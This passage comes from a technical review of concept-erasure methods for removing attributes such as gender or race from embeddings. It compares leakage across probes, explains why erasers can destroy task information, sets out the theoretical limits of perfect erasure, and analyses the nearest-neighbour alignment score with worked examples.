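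Obliviator did reduce probing accuracy to chance in these tests, and Akbari and colleagues recorded what was lost in the process. One experiment used DeepMoji, an encoder trained to predict emojis, and varied how closely race and sentiment were linked in the tweets. The two were unrelated in the balanced version, while in the skewed version 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English.

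| Race accuracy | Sentiment accuracy, balanced tweets | Sentiment accuracy, skewed tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 57.8% |

Reducing the accuracy of race prediction to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point when the tweets were balanced and by almost 15 points when they were skewed. The encoder was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the sample used to fit the eraser.

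Removing the last few points of leakage also took the longest. On frozen BERT vectors from Bias in Bios, Obliviator took about 157 seconds to reduce gender accuracy from 99.4% to 60%, and another 324 seconds to reduce it to chance. An eraser that stops when progress slows is therefore likely to leave several points of leakage.

### Different probes on the same vectors

The amount of leakage measured after erasure depends partly on the probe, even when the vectors stay the same. Simai and colleagues tested this on their own erased vectors using a four-layer neural network, a support vector machine (SVM) with a nonlinear kernel, and a k-nearest-neighbour probe, which gives each vector the most common label among the training vectors closest to it.

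| Probe | Gender, Bias in Bios | Race, DIAL-Mention | Race, DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| SVM | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On DIAL-Mention, the neural network detected a leak of 2.8 points and the nearest-neighbour probe detected one of 7.2. Even with only 5,000 test tweets, the sampling error of each score would be about 1.4 points, so noise alone is unlikely to explain these results. The nearest-neighbour probe detected the most leakage on two of the three datasets but the least on the third, where it scored below chance.

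Simai and colleagues conclude that their main results don't depend on the type of probe. This is reasonable for their comparison of erasers, which often differ by more than ten points in retained task accuracy. It is harder to accept for the claim that race can be predicted only at close to chance in DIAL-Mention, because the neural network's score alone shows less than half of the known leak.

Scale may explain the disagreement. The eraser penalises dependence with a kernel whose width follows the typical distance between vectors, so it responds mainly to broad differences between the groups. Small local clusters of tweets from one group could survive, and a nearest-neighbour probe would be well suited to finding them. Gonen and Goldberg had already examined neighbours this way in 2019, using word vectors that others had tried to rid of gender bias.

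A larger network isn't always a stronger probe. Extra layers make it more flexible but can also make it harder to train. Simai and colleagues use five hidden layers for their main results and warn that the single-layer network common in earlier work would understate leakage. Akbari and colleagues also tried a five-layer network and random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, but these detected less leakage than their usual combination of two-layer networks and SVMs.

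Akbari and colleagues therefore also measured the five-layer network's accuracy on its own training examples, many of which a flexible network can normally memorise. As erasure progressed, training accuracy fell close to chance, which they take as evidence that the two groups' vectors overlap. This check is useful, but like the ordinary test it can mislead when a network is hard to train, as it did for the vectors from their single large encoder.

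Changing the form of vectors can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy without removing any information. Simai and colleagues give an example from steering, which edits a model's internal vectors to change its output. They applied MiMiC, a formula that matches the average and covariance of one group to those of another, to vectors labelled for toxicity. New probes recovered toxicity with 71.3% accuracy from the edited vectors, compared with 86.8% from the originals. But anyone who knows the formula can reverse it, and after Simai and colleagues did so, new probes reached 84.9%.

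Results also depend on which run of an eraser is tested. Simai and colleagues train each method with five random seeds and report the run with the best balance between task accuracy and leakage. The comparison is fair because they apply this rule to every method, but a practitioner who trains an eraser once should expect a somewhat worse result.

### How much the newest erasers leave

Erasure methods have still improved. In the tests by Avitan and colleagues, when damage to the control concept is limited to one point, average leakage falls from 18.3 points with LEACE to 4.3 with Obliviator and 1.6 with MANCE++. With a three-point limit, MANCE++ gets within half a point of chance in 32 of the 37 cases where it meets the limit. The gain is largest for gender, which is closely tied to profession, the control concept. With five points of damage allowed, MANCE++ brings gender to chance in 12 of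 the 13 models, while Obliviator does so in none.

The exact figures warrant caution. Avitan and colleagues measure leakage with only one type of probe, and the disagreement on DIAL-Mention shows what that can miss. Their paper is also inconsistent about Obliviator. In one summary, it meets the one-point limit in all 39 cases, but in another it does so in only 13, with no leakage in any of them.

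The result for Obliviator on gender also seems to conflict with Akbari and colleagues' finding that their method reaches chance. The most likely explanation is that Avitan and colleagues limited how much damage erasure could do. When Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator on BERT vectors from Bias in Bios, gender accuracy fell to about 56%, but profession accuracy fell from 80.5% to about 56%, or to 61% when the eraser could also use the profession labels. Losses of 20 to 25 points would exceed any such limit. Obliviator may well be able to remove gender almost completely, but not while keeping most of the information about profession.

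The method of Simai and colleagues does better on this trade-off. An encoder compresses each vector into 512 numbers, and a decoder must rebuild the original vector from those numbers plus the concept label, here the person's gender. Because the label already supplies gender, the 512 numbers don't need to contain it, and a penalty on statistical dependence reduces how much of it the encoder stores there. The method keeps profession accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy again at about 56%, and it uses no profession labels.

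Longer training removes more gender information but also lowers profession accuracy. Between 200 and 500 passes through the data, gender accuracy falls from 60.4% to 54.7%, close to the chance level of 53.7%, while profession accuracy falls from 76.3% to 72.3%.

Simai and colleagues also prove that no erased version independent of the concept could keep more information about the original vector than the 512 numbers do, provided that the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and the numbers are independent of the concept in the whole population. They note that this is an ideal result, which training isn't guaranteed to reach.

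They therefore tested independence directly, without a probe. They computed HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence, between the erased vectors and the race labels, then shuffled the labels 500 times and recomputed it each time to see what values would arise by chance. They rejected independence if the real value was higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. They ran the test on 20 separate samples of each size. If the vectors were independent of race, about one sample in 20 should fail.

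| Tweets per sample | Rejections in DIAL-Mention | Rejections in DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The original BERT vectors failed the test every time, even with 1,000 tweets, so the eraser had removed a great deal of information about race. But 13 rejections out of 20 are far too many for vectors that carry no such information. A researcher who had tested only samples of 1,000 would have found no sign of a problem. Simai and colleagues say the remaining dependence takes thousands of samples to detect, which is an obstacle for someone with a small labelled dataset. But the full DIAL corpus has 59.2 million tweets.

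## How erasure can remove the wrong information

A gender probe's accuracy can also fall to chance because the eraser destroyed far more than gender. Replacing the representations with constant or random vectors is the extreme case, but ordinary erasers can do this to a lesser degree. If most engineers in a dataset are men, an eraser guided by a gender probe may delete information about profession.

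Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that erasure can remove the wrong information even when conditions seem ideal for the probe. They assume a disentangled representation, which splits into concept features, which change when the concept changes in the input, and task features, which are all the others. In their running example, the concept is gender and the task is to predict profession. They also assume that a linear rule can separate men from women perfectly using the gender features alone, so a gender probe gains no accuracy by using profession.

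### Why the probe uses profession anyway

Many linear rules may separate the two groups, and training picks one. Kumar and colleagues study the max-margin rule, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples. Logistic regression approaches this rule on separable data if training goes on long enough.

Start with a probe that uses only gender features, and tilt it towards profession by a small angle $\theta$. Its score becomes

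$$\cos\theta \cdot (\text{gender score}) + \sin\theta \cdot (\text{profession score}).$$

The gender term shrinks by a fraction of about $\theta^2/2$, while the profession term grows in proportion to $\theta$, so for a small enough angle the gain is larger than the loss. If profession predicts gender correctly for the examples closest to the boundary, tilting the probe moves the boundary away from all of them. The other examples start further away, so a small tilt can bring them slightly closer without reducing the margin. Under this condition, the max-margin probe always gives profession some weight.

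The correlation only has to hold among the closest examples, which may be a small part of the dataset. When there is just one gender feature, Kumar and colleagues also prove the converse, that the probe does not use profession without this correlation.

### A two-dimensional example

Let each person's vector be $(p, g)$, where $p$ encodes profession and $g$ encodes gender. $p$ is positive for engineers and negative for nurses, and $g$ is positive for men and negative for women. The dataset contains all four combinations of profession and gender.

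| Group | Share | Original vector | After one INLP step | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 40% | (2, 1) | (1.2, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.4) |
| Male nurses | 10% | (−2, 3) | (−2.8, 1.4) | (−3.2, 1.6) |
| Female engineers | 10% | (2, −3) | (2.8, −1.4) | (3.2, −1.6) |
| Female nurses | 40% | (−2, −1) | (−1.2, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.4) |

A probe that uses only $g$ is always right, and its closest examples are 1 unit from the boundary. The max-margin probe, which has the direction $(1, 2)/\sqrt5$, is also always right, but every example is $4/\sqrt5 \approx 1.79$ units from its boundary.

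INLP deletes the probe's direction $\hat w$ from each vector $x$:

$$z = x - (\hat w \cdot x)\,\hat w.$$

The projection turns the profession value into $0.8p - 0.4g$, which depends on gender. Consider two new engineers who differ only in gender, a man at $(1, 3)$ and a woman at $(1, -3)$. Before the projection, a profession classifier that checks the sign of the first coordinate labels both as engineers. After the projection, their first coordinates are −0.4 and 2.0, so the same classifier labels the man a nurse and the woman an engineer.

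A linear probe can also still predict gender from the projected vectors with 80% accuracy, by labelling engineers as men and nurses as women. INLP therefore runs another round. The projected vectors all lie on a single line, so removing that direction maps every vector to $(0, 0)$, and accuracy falls to 50% for both gender and profession. Reporting only the gender score would make this look like complete erasure and hide the loss of profession information.

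Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the collapse takes longer. Kumar and colleagues prove that each projection shortens the vectors as long as the new probe's direction isn't a combination of earlier ones and the original vectors have some component along that direction. Later projections can't undo the mixing, because a projection discards information. In the unlikely case that the probe puts all its weight on task features, the first projection damages those features and leaves the concept features untouched.

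### What happened to classifiers that never used the concept

To test this in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers on examples that all had the same concept label, so the classifiers couldn't learn to rely on the concept. A good eraser should leave their predictions unchanged. Kumar and colleagues then froze each classifier and applied INLP, using datasets in which the task and concept labels agreed for a share $\kappa$ of the examples. A $\kappa$ of 0.5 means the two labels are uncorrelated.

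The MultiNLI task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of negation words as the concept. The other two tasks were to predict sentiment in DIAL tweets, with race as the concept, and to detect user mentions in PAN16 tweets, with gender as the concept. At every $\kappa$ above 0.5, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing and the two tweet classifiers to below 60% accuracy.

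They also built a synthetic task of detecting number words in a sentence, with sentence length as the concept. Task accuracy fell to 50% at every $\kappa$, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping INLP when task accuracy starts to drop didn't solve the problem. In the synthetic data with $\kappa = 0.8$, accuracy started to drop at the seventh projection. By then, the mixing shown in the two-dimensional example had made the classifier more sensitive to sentence length than before erasure. Changing only the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

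These results matter for interpretability as well as fairness. In amnesic probing, researchers delete a concept with INLP and interpret a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the model relied on that concept. In these results, accuracy dropped for models that had not relied on it.

For data where nobody can edit the concept directly, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. It uses the minority examples, those that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words:

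$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the tested classifier on minority examples}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on them}}\,\right|.$$

If a clean classifier gets 90% on these examples and the tested one gets 63%, the score is 0.3. But a high score can mean either that the classifier relies on the concept or that it is damaged in general. A classifier reduced to guessing gets 50% and a score of 0.44, even though it uses no information from the input. On the synthetic data, the score correlated well (0.83) with the effect of changing the sentence length, so it is a reasonable guide as long as overall accuracy stays high.

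With adversarial training on MultiNLI, the negation probe's accuracy levelled off instead of falling to 50%, and it levelled off higher when $\kappa$ was larger. This could happen even if the encoder had no negation features left, because contradiction still predicts negation. But the spuriousness score stayed well above zero, which suggests that some of those features remained.

### How far the result extends

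The proofs assume disentangled features, frozen representations and max-margin probes. The experiments still show damage without disentangled features or max-margin probes. On the real datasets, however, each probe trained for only one pass through the data before INLP deleted its direction, so some of the damage may come from poorly trained probes. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the vectors didn't shrink to zero because they contained other features unrelated to the concept.

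INLP may have removed the wrong information. Kumar and colleagues define success as deleting the features that the concept causes and keeping the rest. By that definition, the ideal result in the two-dimensional example is to delete $g$ and keep $p$. But a linear probe would then still predict gender from profession with 80% accuracy, so reducing the probe to chance would require changing profession too.

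The classifiers in their experiments are an extreme case. When $\kappa$ was 0.5, a probe couldn't detect the concept in the frozen vectors, so there was little or nothing to remove. At higher $\kappa$, the probe succeeded by using the task features, so it could fail only after INLP had removed them. Fitting the eraser on data in which the concept and task labels are unrelated avoids much of this problem. On the real datasets, INLP didn't harm the task classifiers when $\kappa$ was 0.5.

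### What LEACE changes

LEACE uses a formula instead of a trained probe, so a badly chosen probe direction can't affect what it removes. For a concept with two values, it removes at most one direction.

In the two-dimensional example, LEACE moves every man by $(-1.2, -1.4)$ and every woman by $(1.2, 1.4)$. Men and women then have the same average vector, and the sign of the first coordinate still identifies the profession of everyone in the table. This is much better than INLP's collapse to zero. But LEACE mixes the features. The new profession value is $0.7p - 0.6g$, so the male engineer at $(1, 3)$ scores −1.1 and the female engineer at $(1, -3)$ scores 2.5.

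The mixing follows from the goal of equal averages. Men are more often engineers, so their average profession score can equal women's only if a man scores lower than a woman in the same profession. He et al. prove the general result. Suppose a linear score averages $c_1$ for engineers and $c_0$ for nurses, regardless of gender. Men then average $0.8c_1 + 0.2c_0$ and women average $0.2c_1 + 0.8c_0$, which are equal only if $c_1 = c_0$. A linear eraser therefore can't equalise the genders overall, equalise them within each profession and also keep a linear profession signal.

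Some newer methods differ in which of these goals they meet. SPLINCE keeps the overall averages equal and preserves the representation's covariance with the task label, so by this proof it must leave gender differences within professions. TC-LEACE, which He and colleagues propose, instead equalises the averages within each profession. In the example, it would delete the separate information in $g$ but leave $p$ unchanged, so a probe could still predict gender from profession.

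He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which is common among patients with that diagnosis. After LEACE, the vectors predicted chest tubes less well than the diagnosis alone did, yet the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear models had lost, and kept leakage of chest-tube information within each diagnosis close to LEACE's. It suits a setting where the recipient is allowed to know the diagnosis, but not an employer who needs scores with the same average for men and women.

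LEACE can also remove all the information in the vectors if the concept has many dimensions. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats an entire second embedding as the concept. In one of its examples, every direction of the original vectors has a small covariance with that embedding. Exact LEACE has to remove any nonzero covariance, so it maps every vector to zero.

### How much can survive perfect erasure

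*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information about the original vectors can survive when the erased ones must be fully independent of the concept. Since the eraser sees only $X$, the erased vector $Z$ has no information about the concept $A$ beyond what $X$ provides. This gives

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X \mid A) = I(Z;X \mid A) \le H(X \mid A),$$

where the second step uses $I(Z;A) = 0$. The limit $H(X \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the original vector that remains once we know the concept. It equals $H(X) - I(X;A)$, so perfect erasure costs at least as many bits as the original vectors carry about the concept. An eraser that keeps more than $H(X \mid A)$ has to leak at least one bit about the concept for every extra bit it keeps.

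For two equally common genders, the minimum loss is at most one bit, but even a loss this small can greatly reduce accuracy on a particular task. In the two-dimensional example, 80% of men and 20% of women are engineers. If $Z$ is independent of gender, any classifier that uses it must predict "engineer" at the same rate $r$ for both. Its error rate is at least $|0.8 - r|$ among men and $|r - 0.2|$ among women, so its average error is at least 30%. Any eraser that achieves independence therefore limits profession accuracy to at most 70%, whereas the original vectors allow 100%. With more than two professions, the minimum average error is half the total variation distance between the distributions of men's and women's professions.

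A drop in profession accuracy after gender erasure may therefore not be due to a flaw in the erasure method. Researchers could compute the unavoidable part of the drop from the labels alone and judge the method by the rest.

An eraser can keep the maximum number of bits and still remove useful ones. The table compares two erasers for the same four groups, and the output of each is independent of gender.

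| Eraser | Information kept | Best profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One code for male engineers and female nurses, another for everyone else | 0.72 bits | 50% |
| Code E for female engineers and a random quarter of male engineers, N for male nurses and a random quarter of female nurses, U for everyone else | 0.72 bits | 70% |

The two-code and three-code erasers both reach the limit $H(X \mid A) \approx 0.72$ bits. The two-code eraser records only whether someone's profession is typical for their gender, which reveals nothing about the profession. The three-code eraser keeps as much information about profession as it can while remaining independent of gender.

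When the vectors in each group have the same set of probabilities, the method proposed in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* pairs vectors of equal probability across the groups and gives each pair one code, regardless of what the vectors mean. In tests on synthetic three-dimensional data of this kind, it kept as much information as perfect erasure allows, with no measured leakage. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked the concept, while FaRM and KRaM hid the concept but lost much of the other information.

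An eraser that can assign codes at random can sometimes reach the limit even when the groups' probabilities differ, although the paper says this is impossible. Suppose all women share one vector and men are split equally between two. The eraser gives the two male vectors the codes 0 and 1, and assigns each woman either code with equal probability. The code is then independent of gender, and the code and gender together identify the original vector, which is the condition for reaching the limit.

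### Measuring damage with control concepts

On real vectors, researchers usually measure damage with control concepts. Avitan and colleagues use profession as the control for gender, helpfulness for safety, and answer preference for sycophancy. They define damage as the drop in the control probe's accuracy, counting any increase as zero. They set damage limits, which they call budgets, of 1, 3, 5 and 10 points. For each limit, they report the edit that brings the concept probe closest to chance without exceeding that limit.

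The test is stricter when the controls are more correlated with the erased attribute. For each of 40 attributes in the CelebA face photographs, Avitan and colleagues use two sets of controls: the five other attributes most correlated with it and the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated include lipstick, heavy makeup and the absence of a beard, while the least correlated include narrow eyes and pale skin. It is much harder to erase gender without losing information about lipstick than without losing information about narrow eyes.

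A control is useful only if the probe could predict it before erasure. With the five-point limit, MANCE++ left helpfulness accuracy unchanged to a tenth of a point in 10 of the 13 language models. It seems more likely that the probe gave every response the same label before and after erasure than that the information was perfectly preserved. Rare attributes cause a similar problem. If 95% of faces lack an attribute and a probe starts at 97% accuracy, even a map that sends every face to the same point lowers accuracy by only two points.

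Some erasers can't meet a given limit for every attribute. Avitan and colleagues define a method's coverage as the number of cases in which it has at least one acceptable edit, and they average leakage over those cases only. The table shows average leakage in points for the most correlated controls, with coverage out of 40 in brackets.

| Method | 1-point limit | 3-point limit | 10-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
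| INLP | 5.8 (40) | 5.6 (40) | 5.5 (40) |
| LEACE and two more directions | 0.5 (12) | 4.0 (34) | 5.1 (40) |
| Obliviator | 0.0 (2) | 0.0 (15) | 0.0 (34) |
| MANCE++ | 0.5 (19) | 2.6 (34) | 1.7 (40) |

LEACE with two more directions makes only one edit per attribute, so its erased vectors are the same in all three columns. Its average still rises tenfold because a looser limit lets in harder attributes. The 28 attributes missing from the 1-point column have an average leakage of about 7 points. Obliviator's perfect score under the 1-point limit comes from only two attributes.

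Avitan and colleagues warn that leakage and coverage must be read together, and point out that Obliviator's average leakage covers only easy attributes. The same caution applies to MANCE++, whose average leakage rises from 0.5 to 2.6 points when the limit loosens from 1 to 3. The looser limit still permits every earlier edit, so it can't increase leakage for attributes already included. The increase comes from the 15 attributes that the stricter limit left out.

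Counting successes out of all 40 attributes avoids this problem. With the 1-point limit, INLP brings 26 attributes to chance, MANCE++ 15 and Obliviator 2. With the 10-point limit, the counts are 26, 36 and 34. These counts are rough because each test uses only 300 images, but they change the ranking under the strictest limit. To compare averages fairly, we could count any attribute without an acceptable edit as not erased, because leaving the vectors unchanged always satisfies the limit.

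Control concepts reveal damage only to attributes that somebody chose and labelled. An eraser could preserve profession and still scramble everything else the vectors encode about a biography. Some researchers therefore also compare each vector's nearest neighbours before and after erasure, which requires no labels.

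## The nearest-neighbour alignment score

The alignment score measures how many of each word's nearest neighbours stay the same after erasure. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues introduced it together with KRaM, because earlier papers had mostly judged retention by accuracy on some later task, and the GloVe gender benchmark doesn't come with one. For $n$ words and a neighbourhood size $k$, the score is

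$$A_k(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(x_i)\cap N_k(z_i)|}{k}.$$

$N_k(x_i)$ is the set of the $k$ words whose original vectors are closest to that of word $i$, and $N_k(z_i)$ is the corresponding set for the erased vectors. The vertical bars denote the number of words in both sets. A score of 1 means that every word kept all $k$ of its neighbours.

The score depends only on the order of the distances from each word. Rotating or enlarging the whole set of vectors doesn't affect it, nor does any other change that preserves this order, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle*.

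### Six words by hand

In this example, each word's vector has two numbers, one for topic and one for gender, and the eraser deletes the gender number. The table lists each word's two nearest neighbours, closest first, excluding the word itself.

| Word | Original vector | Neighbours before | Neighbours after | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 3) | uncle, queen | queen, uncle | 2 |
| queen | (1, −3) | aunt, king | king, uncle | 1 |
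| uncle | (5, 3) | king, actor | aunt, queen | 0 |
| aunt | (7, −3) | queen, uncle | uncle, actor | 1 |
| actor | (11, 3) | uncle, actress | actress, aunt | 1 |
| actress | (14, −3) | actor, aunt | actor, aunt | 2 |

Before erasure, "queen" is 6 units from "aunt", $\sqrt{37} \approx 6.1$ from "king" and $\sqrt{52} \approx 7.2$ from "uncle". After erasure, these distances are 6, 1 and 4, so "uncle" replaces "aunt" as one of the two nearest neighbours of "queen". Across all six words, 7 of the 12 neighbours stay the same, so $A_2 = 7/12 \approx 0.58$.

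"Uncle" loses two male neighbours and gains two female ones. Removing gender should have this effect, but it lowers the score. An eraser that removes gender cannot score 1 if gender helped determine the original neighbours.

### Choices that affect the score

The formula doesn't specify how to measure distance. If three words have vectors (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 1), the nearest neighbour of (1, 0) is (1, 1) by Euclidean distance but (3, 0) by cosine similarity, which compares only directions. Scaling all three vectors to length one makes the two measures agree, but it changes the Euclidean neighbours without erasing anything.

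The choice of distance could matter for KRaM, whose last layer gives every erased vector the same length. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues don't say which distance they used. If they compared Euclidean neighbours of the unscaled GloVe vectors with those of KRaM's output, some of the lost overlap may come from the scaling alone. Computing the score between the original vectors and copies scaled to a common length would show how much.

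Users also have to decide which words can be neighbours. On GloVe these could be the 15,000 gendered words, a larger set that adds neutral words, or the whole vocabulary of 150,000. A word's ten nearest neighbours among 150,000 words are usually much closer to it in meaning than its ten nearest among 15,000, so the same $k$ tests finer distinctions in the whole vocabulary.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this effect can be in *Back into Plato's Cave*, using the same kind of overlap to compare an image model with a language model on pictures and their captions. With $k = 10$, the overlap was 0.135 among 1,024 pairs and 0.008 among 15 million. When $k$ was always 1% of the data, the overlap stayed stable. Scores from datasets of different sizes are therefore comparable only if $k/n$ is similar.

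An eraser may also preserve neighbours better among the words used to fit it than among new ones. *Perplexity-free Parametric t-SNE* (2020), a paper on drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, handles the same problem by measuring overlap first on the training points and then on the training and test points together. Erasure papers could do the same.

### The random floor

Suppose the erased vectors are unrelated to the originals. A word has $k$ original neighbours among the other $n-1$ words, and its new list contains $k$ of those $n-1$ words at random. Each original neighbour therefore has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of being on the new list, and the expected overlap is $k^2/(n-1)$ words. Dividing by $k$ gives

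$$\mathbb{E}[A_k] = \frac{k}{n-1} \approx \frac{k}{n}.$$

Chen and Buja (2009) had already derived this value in *Local Multidimensional Scaling for Nonlinear Dimension Reduction, Graph Drawing and Proximity Analysis* for the same overlap measure, which they used to judge low-dimensional pictures of data. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) gives a proof that holds for any fixed neighbour lists if the two sets of vectors are paired at random.

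Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues derive $k/n$ as the approximate average score of unrelated vectors, but they also describe scores as lying between $k/n$ and 1. This can't be right, because individual scores can fall below the average. For example, six words might form two tight groups of three, so that each word's two nearest neighbours are the rest of its group. If an eraser then spaces the words evenly around a circle, alternating between the groups, every word's two nearest neighbours come from the other group. The score is then 0, although unrelated vectors would average 0.4. Saillenfest and Lemberger correctly give the range as 0 to 1.

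A score well below the floor is evidence that the erased vectors are related to the originals, just as probe accuracy well below 50% on balanced classes is evidence of leakage. On the circle, anyone who knew the eraser could work out a word's old group from its new position.

The floor also depends on whether a word counts as its own neighbour. If it does, one of the $k$ neighbours always matches and the expected score rises to

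$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1 + \frac{(k-1)^2}{n-1}\right).$$

In the six-word example, counting each word as its own neighbour happens to leave the score at 0.58 but raises the floor from 0.40 to 0.60, so the same score goes from better than chance to slightly worse. With 15,000 words, counting them this way makes almost no difference at $k = 7{,}500$, but at $k = 10$ it raises the floor from 0.0007 to about 0.10.

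### Rescaling the score

To compare scores across neighbourhood sizes, we can subtract the floor and divide by the largest possible improvement over it, as Koepke and colleagues do:

$$\tilde A_k = \frac{A_k - k/n}{1 - k/n}.$$

After rescaling, unrelated vectors score 0 on average and perfectly preserved ones score 1. At $k = n/2$, the neighbourhood size that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use, a raw score of 0.65 becomes 0.30 and 0.55 becomes 0.10. An eraser that kept the neighbour lists of 30% of words intact and replaced the rest with random lists would also have a rescaled score of 0.30.

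Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of erasers tested on the same data with the same $k$, but it corrects the impression that an eraser with a score of 0.55 has kept more than half of the structure.

### Accuracy and overlap on GloVe

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report gender accuracy and $A_k$ for erasers on GloVe. KCE is a kernel version of R-LACE. The seven methods from MIFR to ICVAE in the table use estimates or bounds of mutual information.

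| Eraser | Gender accuracy | $A_k$ at $k = n/2$ | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R-LACE | 95.5% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| INLP | 86.3% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| KRaM, linear version | 67.0% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| KRaM | 52.6% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| FaRM | 53.9% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| KCE | 63.5% | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| MIFR | 68.3% | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| CCL | 56.9% | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| CLUB | 98.1% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
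| InfoNCE | 64.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| MINE | 76.8% | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| KNIFE | 50.2% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| ICVAE | 51.5% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Random vectors | 50.2% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

KNIFE is the best eraser by gender accuracy alone, followed by ICVAE and then KRaM. But KRaM has a much higher alignment score than the other two. ICVAE's neighbours match the originals no better than those of random vectors, and KNIFE's match only slightly better.

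KNIFE's small lead over random vectors is unlikely to be due to chance. For unrelated vectors at $k = n/2$, the standard deviation of the score is at most about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, which is 0.004 for 15,000 words and below 0.008 for a test set of 4,500. In either case, KNIFE's 0.53 is at least four standard deviations above the score expected for random vectors.

Among the older methods, those that remove a concept better mostly have lower overlap. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between erasing the concept and keeping other information. Some trade-off is unavoidable, but later results show that gender can be erased with a smaller loss of overlap than KRaM causes.

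Saillenfest and Lemberger ran new implementations of KRaM and FaRM on GloVe, again with $k = n/2$, and compared them with LEOPARD. Their best version of LEOPARD makes the group averages equal, then projects the vectors onto 125 dimensions. It reduced gender accuracy to 51.8% with an alignment score of 0.76, or 0.52 after rescaling. KRaM had 53.7% accuracy and a score of 0.62, and FaRM had 52.7% and 0.67.

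KRaM and FaRM both scored 0.65 in the original results but differed by 0.05 in the new ones, so differences of a few hundredths between erasers may depend on the implementation. LEOPARD's advantage is larger, but some of it could come from KRaM's rescaling of vector lengths if the comparison used Euclidean distance.

### The case of CLUB

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained an eraser using CLUB, which estimates an upper bound on mutual information. A probe still predicted gender from the resulting vectors with 98.1% accuracy, so the eraser had failed to remove gender. This accuracy does not show how much the eraser changed the vectors. CLUB kept few of the neighbours, with a rescaled score of only 0.10, while R-LACE kept most of them and had a similar probing accuracy of 95.5%.

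A successful probe can make the vectors look more intact than they are, so the mistake here would be overstating retention rather than removal. The MINE eraser is a milder case, with 76.8% accuracy and an alignment score of 0.54.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that CLUB may have kept the gender clusters but thoroughly rearranged the words inside them. We can test this by calculating the score that such a rearrangement would produce.

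If 7,500 male-biased and 7,500 female-biased words form two well-separated clusters and $k = 7{,}500$, each word's neighbours are the other 7,499 words in its cluster and one word from the other cluster. Rearranging the words within each cluster can change only that one neighbour, so the score would be almost exactly 1.

Adding 7,500 neutral words as a third cluster raises $k$ to 11,250. Each word's neighbours are then the other 7,499 words in its cluster and 3,751 of the 15,000 outsiders. If the outsiders before and after erasure are unrelated, about 938 of them match by chance, and the score is

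$$\frac{7{,}499 + 938}{11{,}250} \approx 0.75.$$

The score would be 0.67 even with no matching outsiders. CLUB's score of 0.55 is too low for well-separated clusters to have existed both before and after erasure.

The suggestion could still be partly right if the clusters were looser. Let $p$ be the share of a word's original neighbours that have its own gender, and $q$ the share after erasure. If all other structure is lost, and $p$ and $q$ are the same for every word, two equal groups give

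$$A_{n/2} = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

A score of 0.55 fits $p = q = 0.66$, which would mean both sets of vectors group only loosely by gender. It also fits $p = 0.55$ and $q = 1$, which would mean CLUB created tight gender clusters.

The original neighbourhoods seem to have been mixed. After LEOPARD, a probe identified a word's group (male-biased, female-biased or neutral) with 36.3% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. Suppose about a third of each word's neighbours after LEOPARD belonged to its own group. Since 76% of the neighbours were unchanged, at most $33\% + 24\% = 57\%$ of the original neighbours can have belonged to that group. In three well-separated clusters, the share would be 67%.

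A probe can be very accurate even when gender has little effect on which words are neighbours. Suppose the erased vectors have 300 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and gender shifts one of them up by 2.07 for male-biased words and down by 2.07 for female-biased words. A probe that reads this coordinate is 98.1% accurate. The shift adds about 17 to the squared distance between words of opposite gender, but squared distances from a typical word already have a standard deviation of about 42, so only about 58% of a word's nearest 7,500 neighbours would share its gender. If the share was also 58% before erasure and no other information survived, the alignment score would be 0.51.

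CLUB may therefore have left gender readable along a direction that hardly affects distances, while scrambling most of the rest of the representation. This is an inference from two published numbers. Counting the gender labels of nearest neighbours in CLUB's representations would test it directly.

### Half the data is not a local neighbourhood

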